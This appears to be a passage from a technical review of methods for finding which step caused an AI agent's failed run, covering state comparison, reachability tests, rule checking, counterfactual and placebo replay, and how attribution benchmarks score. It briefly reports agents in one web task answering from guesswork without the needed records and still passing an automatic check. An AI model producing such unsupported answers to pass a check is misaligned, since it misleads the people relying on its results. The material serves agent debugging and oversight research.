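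To trace the error from step 4 back to step 2, the analyst must also compare the visible history before and after each step. The history gained a page with a refund rate of 20% at step 2 and an order total of €80 at step 3. A text search for "16" would find neither, because the agent calculated the €16 itself. The analyst has to work out which inputs give that result and then check each one against its source. The order total is correct, but the refund rate from step 2 is out of date.

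This comparison needs more judgement than comparing databases. The visible history grows at almost every step, so a change in it doesn't single out step 2. The page also reached the agent intact, so checking for transmission errors wouldn't help. Someone has to notice that the page is obsolete, perhaps because a successful run of the same task contains a different version.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this search easier by arranging a coding agent's steps in a tree. Each step that changes the code or the environment leads to a new state, while steps that only inspect something stay attached to the state in which they happened. In the refund run, steps 1 to 3 would all be attached to the initial state, and step 4 would lead to a new one. An analyst who starts from the incorrect draft would then find the three preceding reads together.

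The people who labelled the failed runs for CodeTracer worked backwards in a similar way. They began with the output of the failing test, found the step that produced the error, and asked which earlier decision had led to it. They stopped when the preceding steps contained no error. On a sample of runs that two people labelled independently, agreement on the critical step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

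The decisive step is sometimes the first wrong change itself, not an earlier read. Li and colleagues report that agents often find the relevant information and then fail to turn it into a correct change. If the refund agent had read the current policy but miscalculated 10% of €80 as €16, steps 1 to 3 would be correct, and step 4 would be both the first wrong change and the decisive step.

### Testing whether the goal is still reachable

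Naagarajan and Streif's reachability test deals with unfinished states by checking whether a run can still be completed from them. Their collection of failed runs, SILENT-Bench, uses customer-service tasks for which a list of correct write actions exists. If $D_0$ is the database at the start of the task and $G$ the list of reference actions, the test works as follows:

1. Apply the reference actions to a fresh copy of the database. The result is the target state $D^* = G(D_0)$.
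2. Take another fresh copy and replay the agent's own writes one after another. Call the state after the $k$-th write $D_k$.
3. After each write, apply the reference actions to a copy of $D_k$ and compare the result with the target.
4. Report the earliest write after which the two no longer match,

$$k^* = \min\{k : G(D_k) \neq D^*\}.$$

If every $D_k$ still leads to the target, the failure counts as an omission. The test doesn't need a language model because it only replays database actions and compares hashes.

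In the refund case, the reference actions might create a refund of €8, pay it and close the ticket. They would leave out the message, since its wording varies from run to run. Running these actions after step 4 produces a paid refund of €8 but leaves the €16 draft in place, so the result doesn't match the target and the test reports step 4. If the reference solution instead changed the amount in any existing draft, it would overwrite the €16. The test would then report step 5, provided the actions cannot reverse a payout. The reported step therefore depends partly on how the reference solution was written.

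Correct writes can also cause false alarms. If the agent had already refunded the correct €8 and the reference actions refunded it again, the database would contain two refunds and the test would report the agent's refund as the fatal step. The test avoids this error only if repeating a finished action has no further effect, for example because the shop's system rejects a second refund for the same complaint.

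The strict meaning of "reachable" would make binary search exact. If some sequence of allowed actions leads from the state after step 6 to the goal, the goal was also reachable before step 6, by taking step 6 first. So once the goal becomes unreachable, it stays unreachable. This isn't true of a test with a fixed list of reference actions, because the agent may later delete the stray draft, and then the reference actions work again.

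Naagarajan and Streif found a low share, 11.1% (66 of 596 failed runs), but they tested only one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that often gave up and handed the customer to a human. In a smaller set of runs with the same model, 14 of 34 failed airline runs contained only one action.

The share varies widely with the agent and the tasks:

| Tasks | Agent | Failed runs | Runs with a fatal write |
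|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| Airline customer service (τ-bench) | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| Airline customer service (τ-bench) | Mistral-24B | 30 | 0% |
| Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| Telecom customer service (τ²-bench) | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

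The figures for GPT-4.1 may be high because a more capable agent continues where a weaker one gives up, and so has more chances to write something harmful. But τ²-bench is a different benchmark from τ-bench, so the agent cannot be the whole explanation. The share may be low in software repair because file edits are usually easy to reverse. An operator would have to measure the share for their own agent before relying on this test to identify a step.

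When the failure is an omission, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, so even a rule that always selects the last step scores well on these runs.

### Checking rules when no correct final state is known

A shop that receives a new complaint can check each step against general rules about what an agent may do, even though it lacks the reference solution that comes with a benchmark.

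AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, automates this for transcripts of failed runs. A language model turns the descriptions of the tools and any written policy into constraints that apply to every run. It adds others that follow from the task and from what the tools have returned so far. Each constraint $C$ has a guard $G_C$, which determines when it applies, and an assertion $\Phi_C$, which must then hold. At step $k$ the result is

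$$\text{eval}_C(k) = \begin{cases} \text{skip} & \text{if } G_C \text{ does not apply at step } k,\\ \Phi_C \text{ (satisfied or violated)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The guard applies when the agent states the number of options, and the assertion recounts them in the tool's response. Ordinary code can check such a rule, while a language model checks rules that code cannot express. AgentRx logs all violations with the evidence for each. Another model receives the log and the transcript and identifies the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. It can ignore violations it classifies as harmless.

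For the refund agent, one rule might require every refund the agent creates to match the amount in the current policy. Step 4 violates this rule. Another might require every policy page the agent opens to be current. Step 2 violates that one, so rules can catch a step that only reads, which comparing environment states would miss. But a person or a model has to think of the rule first. A constraint derived from what the agent read would not help here, because €16 is the amount on the outdated page.

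Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 115 failed runs in which people had marked the critical step. The runs came from retail customer service (τ-bench), Microsoft's incident-handling system Flash, and Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. The baseline was the same model reading the transcript without a violation log. Some variants also gave it a checklist of yes/no questions about nine kinds of error. The figures are the percentage of runs in which the model named exactly the marked step:

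| Runs | Transcript only | With violation log | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 from τ-bench | 32.2% | 47.1% | 54.0% (log, step chosen before the kind of error) |
| 42 from Flash | 80.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% (checklist, no log) |
| 44 from Magentic-One | 31.8% | 25.0% | 31.8% (checklist, no log) |

The violation log clearly helped on τ-bench, where written policies and structured tool calls give precise rules to check. In the best variant, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 54.0%. Wrong answers also landed closer to the marked step, with the average distance falling from 5.7 steps to 2.4. But with only 29 runs, the accuracy gain amounts to about six more correct answers, and Barke and colleagues chose the best variant using those same runs. The default variant reached 48.3%.

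Flash runs have a median length of three steps, so accuracy is high partly because there are few steps to choose from. On Magentic-One, the log made the result worse. These runs contain 6.7 failures on average, and the agents recover from many of them. A long list of violations can distract the model from the one that mattered. Generating the constraints step by step worked better on the 27 Magentic-One runs with at most 50 steps, raising accuracy from 42.0% to 46.9%.

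### Searching backwards through screenshots

Rules are hard to write for an agent that operates a desktop through mouse clicks, because its record is mostly images. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging agent built for these cases. For any step, it can retrieve the screenshots from immediately before and after the action, along with the action itself and the original agent's written reasoning.

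The debugging agent starts at the last step of the failed run and works backwards. At each step it inspects, it compares what was on the screen, what the original agent intended, what it did, and what the screen showed afterwards. It decides whether the step introduced a new mistake or only inherited an earlier one, and it reports the earliest step with a new mistake. To save space, it drops older screenshots as it goes but keeps written notes on them. A language model has to judge both what changed and whether the change was wrong, whereas in a database comparison software finds the differences.

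To evaluate the method, people marked the root cause in 204 failed runs of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Two annotators agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of the runs before discussing their answers. The main comparison used 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the debugging model, the search found the marked step in 29.2% of these runs, up from 20.8% when the same model diagnosed each run in a single pass. The figure rose from 22.2% to 29.2% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the debugging model, and from 23.6% to 25.0% with Qwen 3.5.

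The other 60 runs came from two other agents, 30 from each. Testing three debugging models on each set gave six more comparisons. Exact accuracy rose in four and fell in two. Each fall was a difference of one run, which is weak evidence on its own. All these models now have successors, which may do better.

It is unclear how much the paired screenshots contributed, because the single-pass version also saw only the last few screenshots and couldn't choose which steps to inspect. Even the better version missed the marked step in most runs.

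Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagnoses were still useful for repair. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet restarted its 144 failed runs shortly before the suspected step, it completed 20 with only the earlier history, 41 with Gemini's diagnosis and 46 with the human annotators' diagnosis. Gemini's diagnosis helped almost as much as the human one, although it named the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs. An agent can benefit from a hint that is only roughly right, so a successful restart with a diagnosis doesn't prove that the named step caused the failure.

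## How can rerunning from a saved state test whether a step was the cause?

In the refund run, comparing states points to the draft at step 4, and the visible history links that draft to the outdated policy opened at step 2. Neither step has yet been shown to have caused the failure.

An analyst who suspects step 2 can test it by counterfactual replay:

1. Restore the environment, the running programs and the visible history to what they were just before step 2.
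2. Carry out a different action in place of the agent's own. Here, that means opening the current policy.
3. Add the result to the visible history and let the same agent continue on its own, with the same model and settings.
4. Repeat all this several times and count how many continuations end with a refund of €8.

Everything before the change stays the same, but the agent chooses all later steps again. Copying the old step 4 would produce a draft of €16 whatever the policy was.

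*AgenTracer* (2025) used this idea to build training data. It replaced agents' actions with guidance assumed to be correct and looked for the step where this made the run succeed. It combined the results with deliberately inserted faults to label more than 2,000 failed runs.

### Why one successful rerun proves little

Agents choose partly at random, so a rerun can end differently even if nobody changes anything. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of web agents and reran each task three times with the same configuration. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once, even though the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was zero.

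Chance can also turn a failure into a success. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested second attempts on 1,068 failures in written reasoning, without tools. Models recovered 18.5% of the failures when given a diagnosis of their mistake and 15.1% when they simply tried again. The diagnosis helped, but a second attempt alone accounts for most of the recoveries.

Suppose the refund agent would reach €8 in 30% of continuations from some saved state without any correction. An analyst who changes a harmless step, reruns the agent up to five times and accepts a single success as proof will blame that step with a probability of

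$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

A rerun can even produce the right answer while the fault is still there. In one task from Luan and colleagues' collection, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They failed because the text they extracted from web pages did not contain the weather records. In a complete rerun, the agents didn't find the records either, but they answered 30%, which passed the automatic check. They acknowledged relying on general historical patterns.

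### The placebo replay

A placebo replay measures how often the agent would have recovered anyway. The analyst restores the same state, carries out the agent's *original* action, and lets the agent continue. Only the action differs from the counterfactual replay, so both include any disturbance from stopping and restarting the agent.

*ReplayRCA* turns the comparison into a score called causal repair. Suppose the analyst runs $k$ continuations of each kind, of which $r$ succeed with the replacement and $q$ succeed with the original action. In percentage points, the score is

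$$\text{causal repair} = 100 \cdot \frac{r - q}{k}.$$

Suppose the refund agent pays €8 in five of five continuations after reading the current policy, and in one of five after opening the outdated one again. Causal repair is then $100\% - 20\% = +80$ points. A negative score means the replacement made things worse.

Five continuations of each kind are enough to detect only large effects. If the replacement made no difference, a result as favourable as five successes against one would still occur about 2% of the time, and one as favourable as three against none about 8% of the time. An analyst needs roughly 40 continuations of each kind to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 50%, by the usual statistical standards.

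Comparing states first makes sense because it leaves fewer steps to test by rerunning. With five replacements and five placebos per step, testing every step of a 40-step run would take 400 continuations, each with its own series of model calls. Testing two suspected steps would take only 20.

### Thirteen models and 62 failures

*ReplayRCA* applied the score to failures in a simulated online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries and handle product recalls. The tasks have built-in traps, such as an outdated policy. The failing agents were small models, and their failed runs averaged 66 steps.

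The benchmark includes only failures that recurred. An agent had to fail a task in at least two of three attempts. It also had to fail at least four of five placebo replays that started just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail. For the 62 failures that remained, the average success rate of those replays was 3.5%.

Thirteen models then diagnosed each failure. Each model was shown the complete run and told that the run had failed, but not why. It had to name one step and a replacement for the action at that step. The software removed or shortened free text in the replacement action so that the model could not use the text to give the agent instructions. Each replacement and each placebo was followed by $k = 5$ continuations.

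| What the replay changed | Continuations that succeeded | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|
| Step chosen by Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 points |
| Step chosen by Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 points |
| Step chosen by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | +42.3 points |
| Step chosen by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 points |
| Nothing (original action at a random step) | 27.7% | −0.6 points |

Grok 4.7 had the highest score and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest. This ranking means little because none of the 78 pairwise differences among the thirteen models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose to +47.4. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model produced a repair in any continuation.

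The last row of the table shows that agents often recovered by themselves, even on failures selected for being persistent. The recovery rate is much higher than 3.5%, probably because a random step often comes before the mistake. Replaying that earlier step lets the agent reach the critical point again and choose differently. If the analyst replays the mistaken action itself, the continuation already includes the mistake.

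The placebo therefore has to start at the same step as the repair. *ReplayRCA* subtracted between 2.2 and 11.6 points, depending on the model, although it describes the 27.7% as the recovery that the placebo removes from every score. The varying subtraction affects the comparison between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their repairs succeeded almost equally often, but DeepSeek V4 Pro more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway.

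These results come from one simulated shop, and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on each failure changed by an average of 21 points.

Four models also monitored the 62 runs live and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when explaining the failures afterwards and +30.6 when trying to catch them live. The other three models showed no significant gap between the two tasks.

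### Thirteen diagnoses of one failure

*ReplayRCA* also shows in detail the failure on which the models disagreed most. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued refunds at steps 39 to 42, e-mailed the customer at step 43, and declared the task finished at step 44. The final check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail. The models named three different steps:

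| Step | Replacement | Models | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | look up an order | 3 | 1 to 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 to +60 |
| 42 | refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | send a different e-mail | 9 | 4 to 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 to +80 |

With the nine replacement e-mails, 43 of 45 continuations succeeded, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result for step 43. The evidence for step 34 is weaker because, even with the better repairs, the difference was only three successes to none.

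The final check found a fault only in the e-mail, so the original refund at step 42 was correct. The diagnosing model's replacement paid the customer too much, and the agent could not take the money back. Without a placebo, the five failed continuations might have suggested that the run was already beyond repair. But in the placebo runs, which kept the original refund, the agent succeeded in three of five continuations.

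The placebos also suggest that the e-mail caused the failure. When the agent repeated the original refund at step 42 and then wrote a new e-mail, it succeeded in three of five runs. When it repeated the original e-mail at step 43, it succeeded in only one, though a difference of two successes in five runs could easily be chance. Rerunning from an earlier step doesn't always raise the success rate, either. From step 34 the agent never succeeded, perhaps because it had to issue at least four refunds again and could make new mistakes.

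### Other ways to intervene

Replacing one action is a strict test. Telling the agent what went wrong can be easier, but then the rerun may succeed because of the hint rather than because the right step was chosen.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a suspected step, replays the run with a correction written for that diagnosis, and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. If the correction turns the failure into a success, the difference between the two runs is used as evidence when choosing the final step. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to inspect the run. The gain was largest on runs with structured tool calls.

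Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that the correction in REFLECT is a repair message added to the recorded conversation. The method includes placebo controls and tries corrections at the wrong step, which helps separate the effect of where the correction is made from the effect of receiving help.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, try up to three replacements for each step $s_i$. Their causal responsibility score is

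$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbb{I}\left[\text{the run succeeds with replacement } k\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One success in three is enough to call a step responsible, and the score subtracts no placebo. If an agent recovers by itself 30% of the time, even three useless replacements will produce at least one success with a probability of 66%.

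CausalFlow counted 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) as repaired, but it reran the later steps on only one of its four benchmarks, MBPP, which consists of short programming tasks. On the other three (school mathematics, web questions and medical browsing), it predicted whether the changed run would succeed. These predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

On MBPP, CausalFlow repaired 201 of 488 failures (41.2%), although the reported 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 tasks. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80.3%. It changed more of the text and did not identify a responsible step, so a high repair rate is weak evidence that a method has found the cause.

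*DoVer* (2025) treats each attribution as a hypothesis to test. It works with teams of agents led by a coordinator and requires software that can save and resume their state. Bonagiri and colleagues describe how it splits a run into trials wherever the coordinator makes a new plan, and forms a hypothesis from the log of each run. It then edits a plan or a message at the suspected point and lets the team continue. This suits failures in which one agent gave another a bad instruction. *DoVer* also found that numbering the steps helps a model name the right one.

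Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which uses a run's log to reconstruct the part before the suspected step. It restarts the team of agents and, whenever they call a model or a tool, returns the recorded answer instead of making a new call. If a call doesn't match the record, the replay stops. At the suspected step, SymTrace adds a repair instruction, and the agents continue with live calls.

They compared several strategies on 536 failed web tasks:

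| Strategy | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with a repair instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

*ReplayRCA* correctly cites 6.90% as the share of failures that unguided reruns repair, but this counts any failure with at least one success in three attempts, so the rate for a single rerun was lower. The 6.90% is far below the 27.7% from the simulated shop because the tasks, the agents and the selection of failures all differ. An analyst has no standard rate of spontaneous recovery to subtract.

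The random step is a weaker control than a placebo at the suspicious step, because the agents received no repair instruction at the random step. The rise from 3.73% to 20.15% could come from the better location, the instruction, or both. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two.

### Does the restored run continue as the original did?

A replay is evidence about the original failure only if the restored state behaves like the original one. Replay agreement is the rate at which it does so when nothing is changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured it in 24 states of a simulated tool environment. They used a fixed script instead of an agent to rule out differences caused by a model. The environment made tool calls fail at random, with a probability of 5% or 20%.

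They saved each state, restored it and compared the continuation with the live run. The restored data were identical to the saved data, byte for byte. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the continuations differed:

| Comparison | 5% of calls fail | 20% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot with the live run | 9 | 20 |
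| Snapshot plus random-stream position with the live run | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots left out part of the process state. A computer produces "random" numbers as a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. The live run had already used some of these numbers by the time of the snapshot, but the restored copies started again from the beginning of the sequence, so different tool calls failed. All five copies had the same error, so they matched one another exactly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, every difference from the live run disappeared.

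The final outcomes never differed, because the script repeated each failed call until it worked. Comparing only successes and failures would have missed the problem. The experiment used no model, so it also can't show whether such differences matter in practice. A real agent might repeat a failed call too, or it might try something else and get a different result.

In a second environment, AppWorld, a restoration failed without any error message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the running program kept using the database already in its memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

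The placebo doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from the same restored state as the repair and can only show that one action works better than another in that state. Suppose the refund shop has deleted the outdated policy since the failure, and the snapshot doesn't include the knowledge base. In the placebo replay, the agent tries to open the old page, can't find it, looks up the current policy and pays €8. The placebo succeeds as often as the repair, so step 2 looks harmless. To detect the mistake, the analyst has to check that the restored agent receives the same page as before.

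*ReplayRCA* performs this kind of check. It reaches a state by repeating all the recorded actions from the start, and verifies that every result is identical to the original before it changes anything. This is possible because its simulated shop always responds the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement of replay agreement in REFLECT, CausalFlow or *DoVer*.

Luan and colleagues used SymTrace to measure how often the same failure came back when they changed nothing. It returned in 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. A language model judged whether two failures were the same and made some mistakes. In most cases the software had only two or three recorded events to reuse, so nearly everything after them was new. With at least nine recorded events, the advantage over a complete rerun grew to about 26 percentage points. Live websites caused some of the remaining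 differences. For example, Wikipedia answered a request in one original run but rejected it during the replay.

An exact match may be impossible if another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable calls returned the same text, while all 34 did on a system they controlled. The sample is tiny, but an analyst who uses a hosted model should expect to compare success rates over many continuations instead of individual actions.

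### When two screens show the same state

When an agent works through the screen, an analyst may not have access to the data behind it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such agents can undo their own mistakes, which required a way to tell when an agent had succeeded. Matching screenshots are not enough, because the agent may have changed a hidden configuration file.

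They therefore count two states as equivalent only if they pass two tests. The visible screens must match, and the same later actions must lead to the same outcome. In practice, Bang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They record a successful run and repeat its actions several times, keeping the run only if it succeeds every time.
2. They return to a point in the middle and let a model lead the computer into a wrong state.
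3. The agent tries to get back to that point.
4. Software carries out the remaining actions of the original run. If the task succeeds and the recovered screen matched the original, the recovery counts.

They compared this method with simpler ones by how well each matched human judgement. It won 82% of the comparisons against a version without the screen test and 63% against a version without the later actions. It won only 54% against GPT-5.4, which judged the recovery directly.

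The same criterion can test a restored snapshot, as long as there is a successful run whose remaining actions the software can repeat. The test covers only the parts of the state that those actions depend on. For example, if the damaged configuration file affects printing and the remaining actions don't print anything, the two states will pass as equivalent.

Another experiment by Bang and colleagues shows why the choice of step needs its own control. They let an agent resume failed desktop tasks from different earlier states. Resuming one step before the suspected error worked better than starting over, especially with few attempts, but so did resuming from a random earlier step. Because the random step was chosen without a diagnosis, part of the benefit came from keeping some of the work already done.

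### What a successful repair shows

If a replacement clearly beats its placebo from a faithfully restored state, changing that step was sufficient to make this agent succeed more often. But there may be several such steps in one run. In the refund case, a set of invented results could look like this:

| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the current policy | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
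| 2 | open the current policy | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | draft a refund of €8 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | correct the draft to €8 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 6 | send an e-mail announcing €8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The replay confirms four steps where someone could have saved the run. Intervening at step 5 works because the agent hasn't paid out the money yet. Step 6 is too late, assuming the shop can't recall the payout.

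More than one step can earn a high score, so a high score doesn't identify the decisive one. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Repairing either step earns full credit.

The earliest step where a replacement fixes the run isn't necessarily the decisive one either. In the table, that is step 1, where the agent only read the ticket and did nothing wrong. Replacing step 1 works because it gives the agent the right policy before it can open the wrong one. To find the decisive step, the analyst should count only replacements that correct a mistake made at the step they replace, which leads to step 2. The analyst has to judge what counts as a mistake, because the success rates don't show this.

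An unsuccessful repair is harder to interpret. The step may be harmless, or the analyst may have chosen the wrong replacement, as the diagnoses of the shop's e-mail failure illustrate. The agent may also repeat the mistake later, particularly if the replacement only shows it information and lets it decide what to do. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, which could explain some of the five failures that none of the thirteen models repaired.

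## How accurate are current methods, and what do their scores measure?

Testing a diagnosis by replay takes many reruns for each failure. Most studies avoid this by collecting failed runs in which the responsible step is already labeled and counting how often a method identifies the labeled step. Their scores therefore depend on how the labels were made as well as on the method.

### Scoring a diagnosis

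Step accuracy is usually the share of failed runs in which the method names exactly the labeled step, as in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026). Suppose the label in the refund case is step 2, where the agent opened the outdated policy. A method that names the draft at step 4 gets no credit for that run, although an analyst who starts reading there would soon find the policy.

Some studies also count near misses. In a seven-step run where step 2 is the labelled error, a tolerance of two steps would count any answer from step 1 to step 4 as correct, which is four of the seven possible answers. A tolerance is more informative on long runs. TRAIL is a collection of agent runs, averaging about 32 recorded steps, in which people marked the errors. When Naagarajan and Streif tested GPT-4o on 143 of these runs, it never named the labelled step and came within two steps of it in 18%.

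For teams of agents, studies also measure how often a method names the responsible agent. This is easier than naming the step because a run has fewer agents than steps. When several agents can share the blame, scores depend heavily on the measure used. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and blaming every agent in every conversation scored 49.2%. When only the exact set counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

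### From Who&When to current results

Most of this work started from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that it contains 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems, both running on GPT-4o. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 runs averaging 8.7 steps. Magentic-One, whose team is fixed, produced the other 58, averaging 51.6 steps. Zhang and colleagues call the CaptainAgent runs "algorithm-generated" and the Magentic-One runs "hand-crafted", after the way the teams were built.

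When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the transcripts, its best step accuracy was about 25% on the short runs and 9% on the long ones. Naagarajan and Streif collected published results for specialized systems in October 2026, and the best of these systems reached 51.6% on the short runs and 29.3% on the long ones.

Much of this progress may come from better models. The commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2026 reached up to 52% on short runs and 39% on long ones from the same collection. The prompt matters too. When Naagarajan and Streif tested GPT-4o with their own prompt, it scored 30.2% on the short runs and 17.2% on the long ones, well above its 2025 results. A difference between two published figures can therefore come from the model or the prompt, even when researchers credit a new method.

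### Do states and reruns improve attribution?

The Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received. In the refund case, a transcript like this would include the €16 draft but not necessarily the policy page it was based on. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably use these transcripts to find the responsible step in at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

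TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent. For every step, it records the full input to the model, the output and any tool results. It also includes a description of each system and an environment for repeating the runs. The part that *ReCast* (2026) used covers the two agent teams, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, and has an average of 25.1 candidate steps per run.

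Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record and measured how well a model that could search the rest found the labelled step and agent:

| What the model could read | Correct step | Correct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 30% | 66% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 23% | 57% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 19% | 56% |
| Outputs only | 17% | 54% |

The inputs correspond to the visible history. Recording them clearly helps, as the refund case would suggest, because they show whether an agent misread a page or read an outdated one. When given only outputs, a simpler method that reads everything at once scored 16%, close to what Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model.

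Rerunning added much less, raising average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 to 73 correct answers out of 220 runs. The method picked candidate steps from the record, restarted the system at those points and checked what changed. When it did not know the correct result of the task, the gain shrank to three runs. Differences this small could be chance. The scoring may also hide some of the benefit, because a rerun that exposes a wrong label counts as an error.

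Chen and colleagues did not test before-and-after snapshots. Their records contain tool results but no state differences, so the experiment supports saving the visible history but does not show how much a database comparison would add. AgentRx, which checked tool calls against rules, showed a gain on structured customer-service tasks and a loss on Magentic-One.

Hu, Shukla and Huang varied access to the environment more directly in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They had three models decide whether a coding agent's failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task, such as an unreliable test. Each model worked with text only, with read-only access, or with a sandbox where it could run code. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, had a kappa agreement of 0.833 with human labels, compared with 0.929 between the human annotators. But the benefit of running code depended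 on the model, and none of the models had to identify the step that caused the failure.

Early mistakes remain hard to find even with complete records. On Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, step accuracy was 52% when the labelled step was in the last third of the run and 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error often stays invisible until later work fails.

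Later results on TraceElephant don't always use the recorded inputs that set it apart. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) discards them so that the runs have the same form as those in Who&When. Its TraceElephant scores therefore measure attribution from outputs only.

### What the labels build into the score

Human annotators usually judge what would have happened if a step had been corrected, without testing it. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looked for the earliest step that directly caused the failure, but did not have to run a corrected version. They also saw suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. People made the final decision, but the suggestions may have influenced them. That would favour later judges that reason like those three models.

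Different definitions can lead to different labels for the same run. Suppose the shop had a second agent that approved every refund. Zhang and colleagues would still label step 2, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction rescues the run. Chen and colleagues would label the approval, because they blame a checker that was responsible for catching the error if the run could still have recovered up to that point. Even with detailed rules, Chen and colleagues' annotators often differed in their first answers about the step. Their agreement was only 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

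Labeling a single step also leaves out other mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026), which uses the Who&When labels for part of its scoring, warns that a run may contain poor steps other than the one marked decisive. In TRAIL, 81.1% of the 143 runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined had more than one marked error, and the average was about four.

Injecting errors avoids this ambiguity. Liu, Xi and colleagues did this in 2026 for *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks. Their software replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, causes a mistake at a chosen step, and lets the agent continue, so the location of the mistake is known. But the score measures how well a method finds artificial mistakes, which may differ from the ones agents make by themselves.

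Labels can also come from replay. In *AgenTracer*, a model that knows the task's correct answer corrects each failed run one step at a time, starting from the beginning. The run continues after each correction, and the first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.

This search favours early steps, because it tries each correction once and stops at the first success. Suppose the real mistake is at step 10 and a run succeeds by luck in 10% of reruns from each earlier step. The search would then stop too soon with a probability of

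$$1 - 0.9^9 \approx 61\%.$$

The correcting model has instructions not to reveal the complete solution, but a hint given at a harmless early step could still make the run succeed. *ReplayRCA* uses no labels and instead scores whether a repair raises the success rate above that of a placebo.

### How well can a rule do without reading the run?

If most labels are at the end of a run, a rule that always names the last step will score well. Naagarajan and Streif tested this rule on three groups of failed runs in SILENT-Bench. It was right in 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's airline runs, 88% of Llama-3.1-8B's airline runs and 96% of its retail runs. GPT-4o, which read the runs, did worse on all three groups.

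The high scores come largely from Naagarajan and Streif's convention of labelling omissions at the point where the agent gave up. They also scored only the 38 failures in which replay confirmed that a step had made the goal unreachable. On those failures, the best position-based rule scored 44.2% and random guessing scored 42.5%. Random guessing scored this high because the runs are very short.

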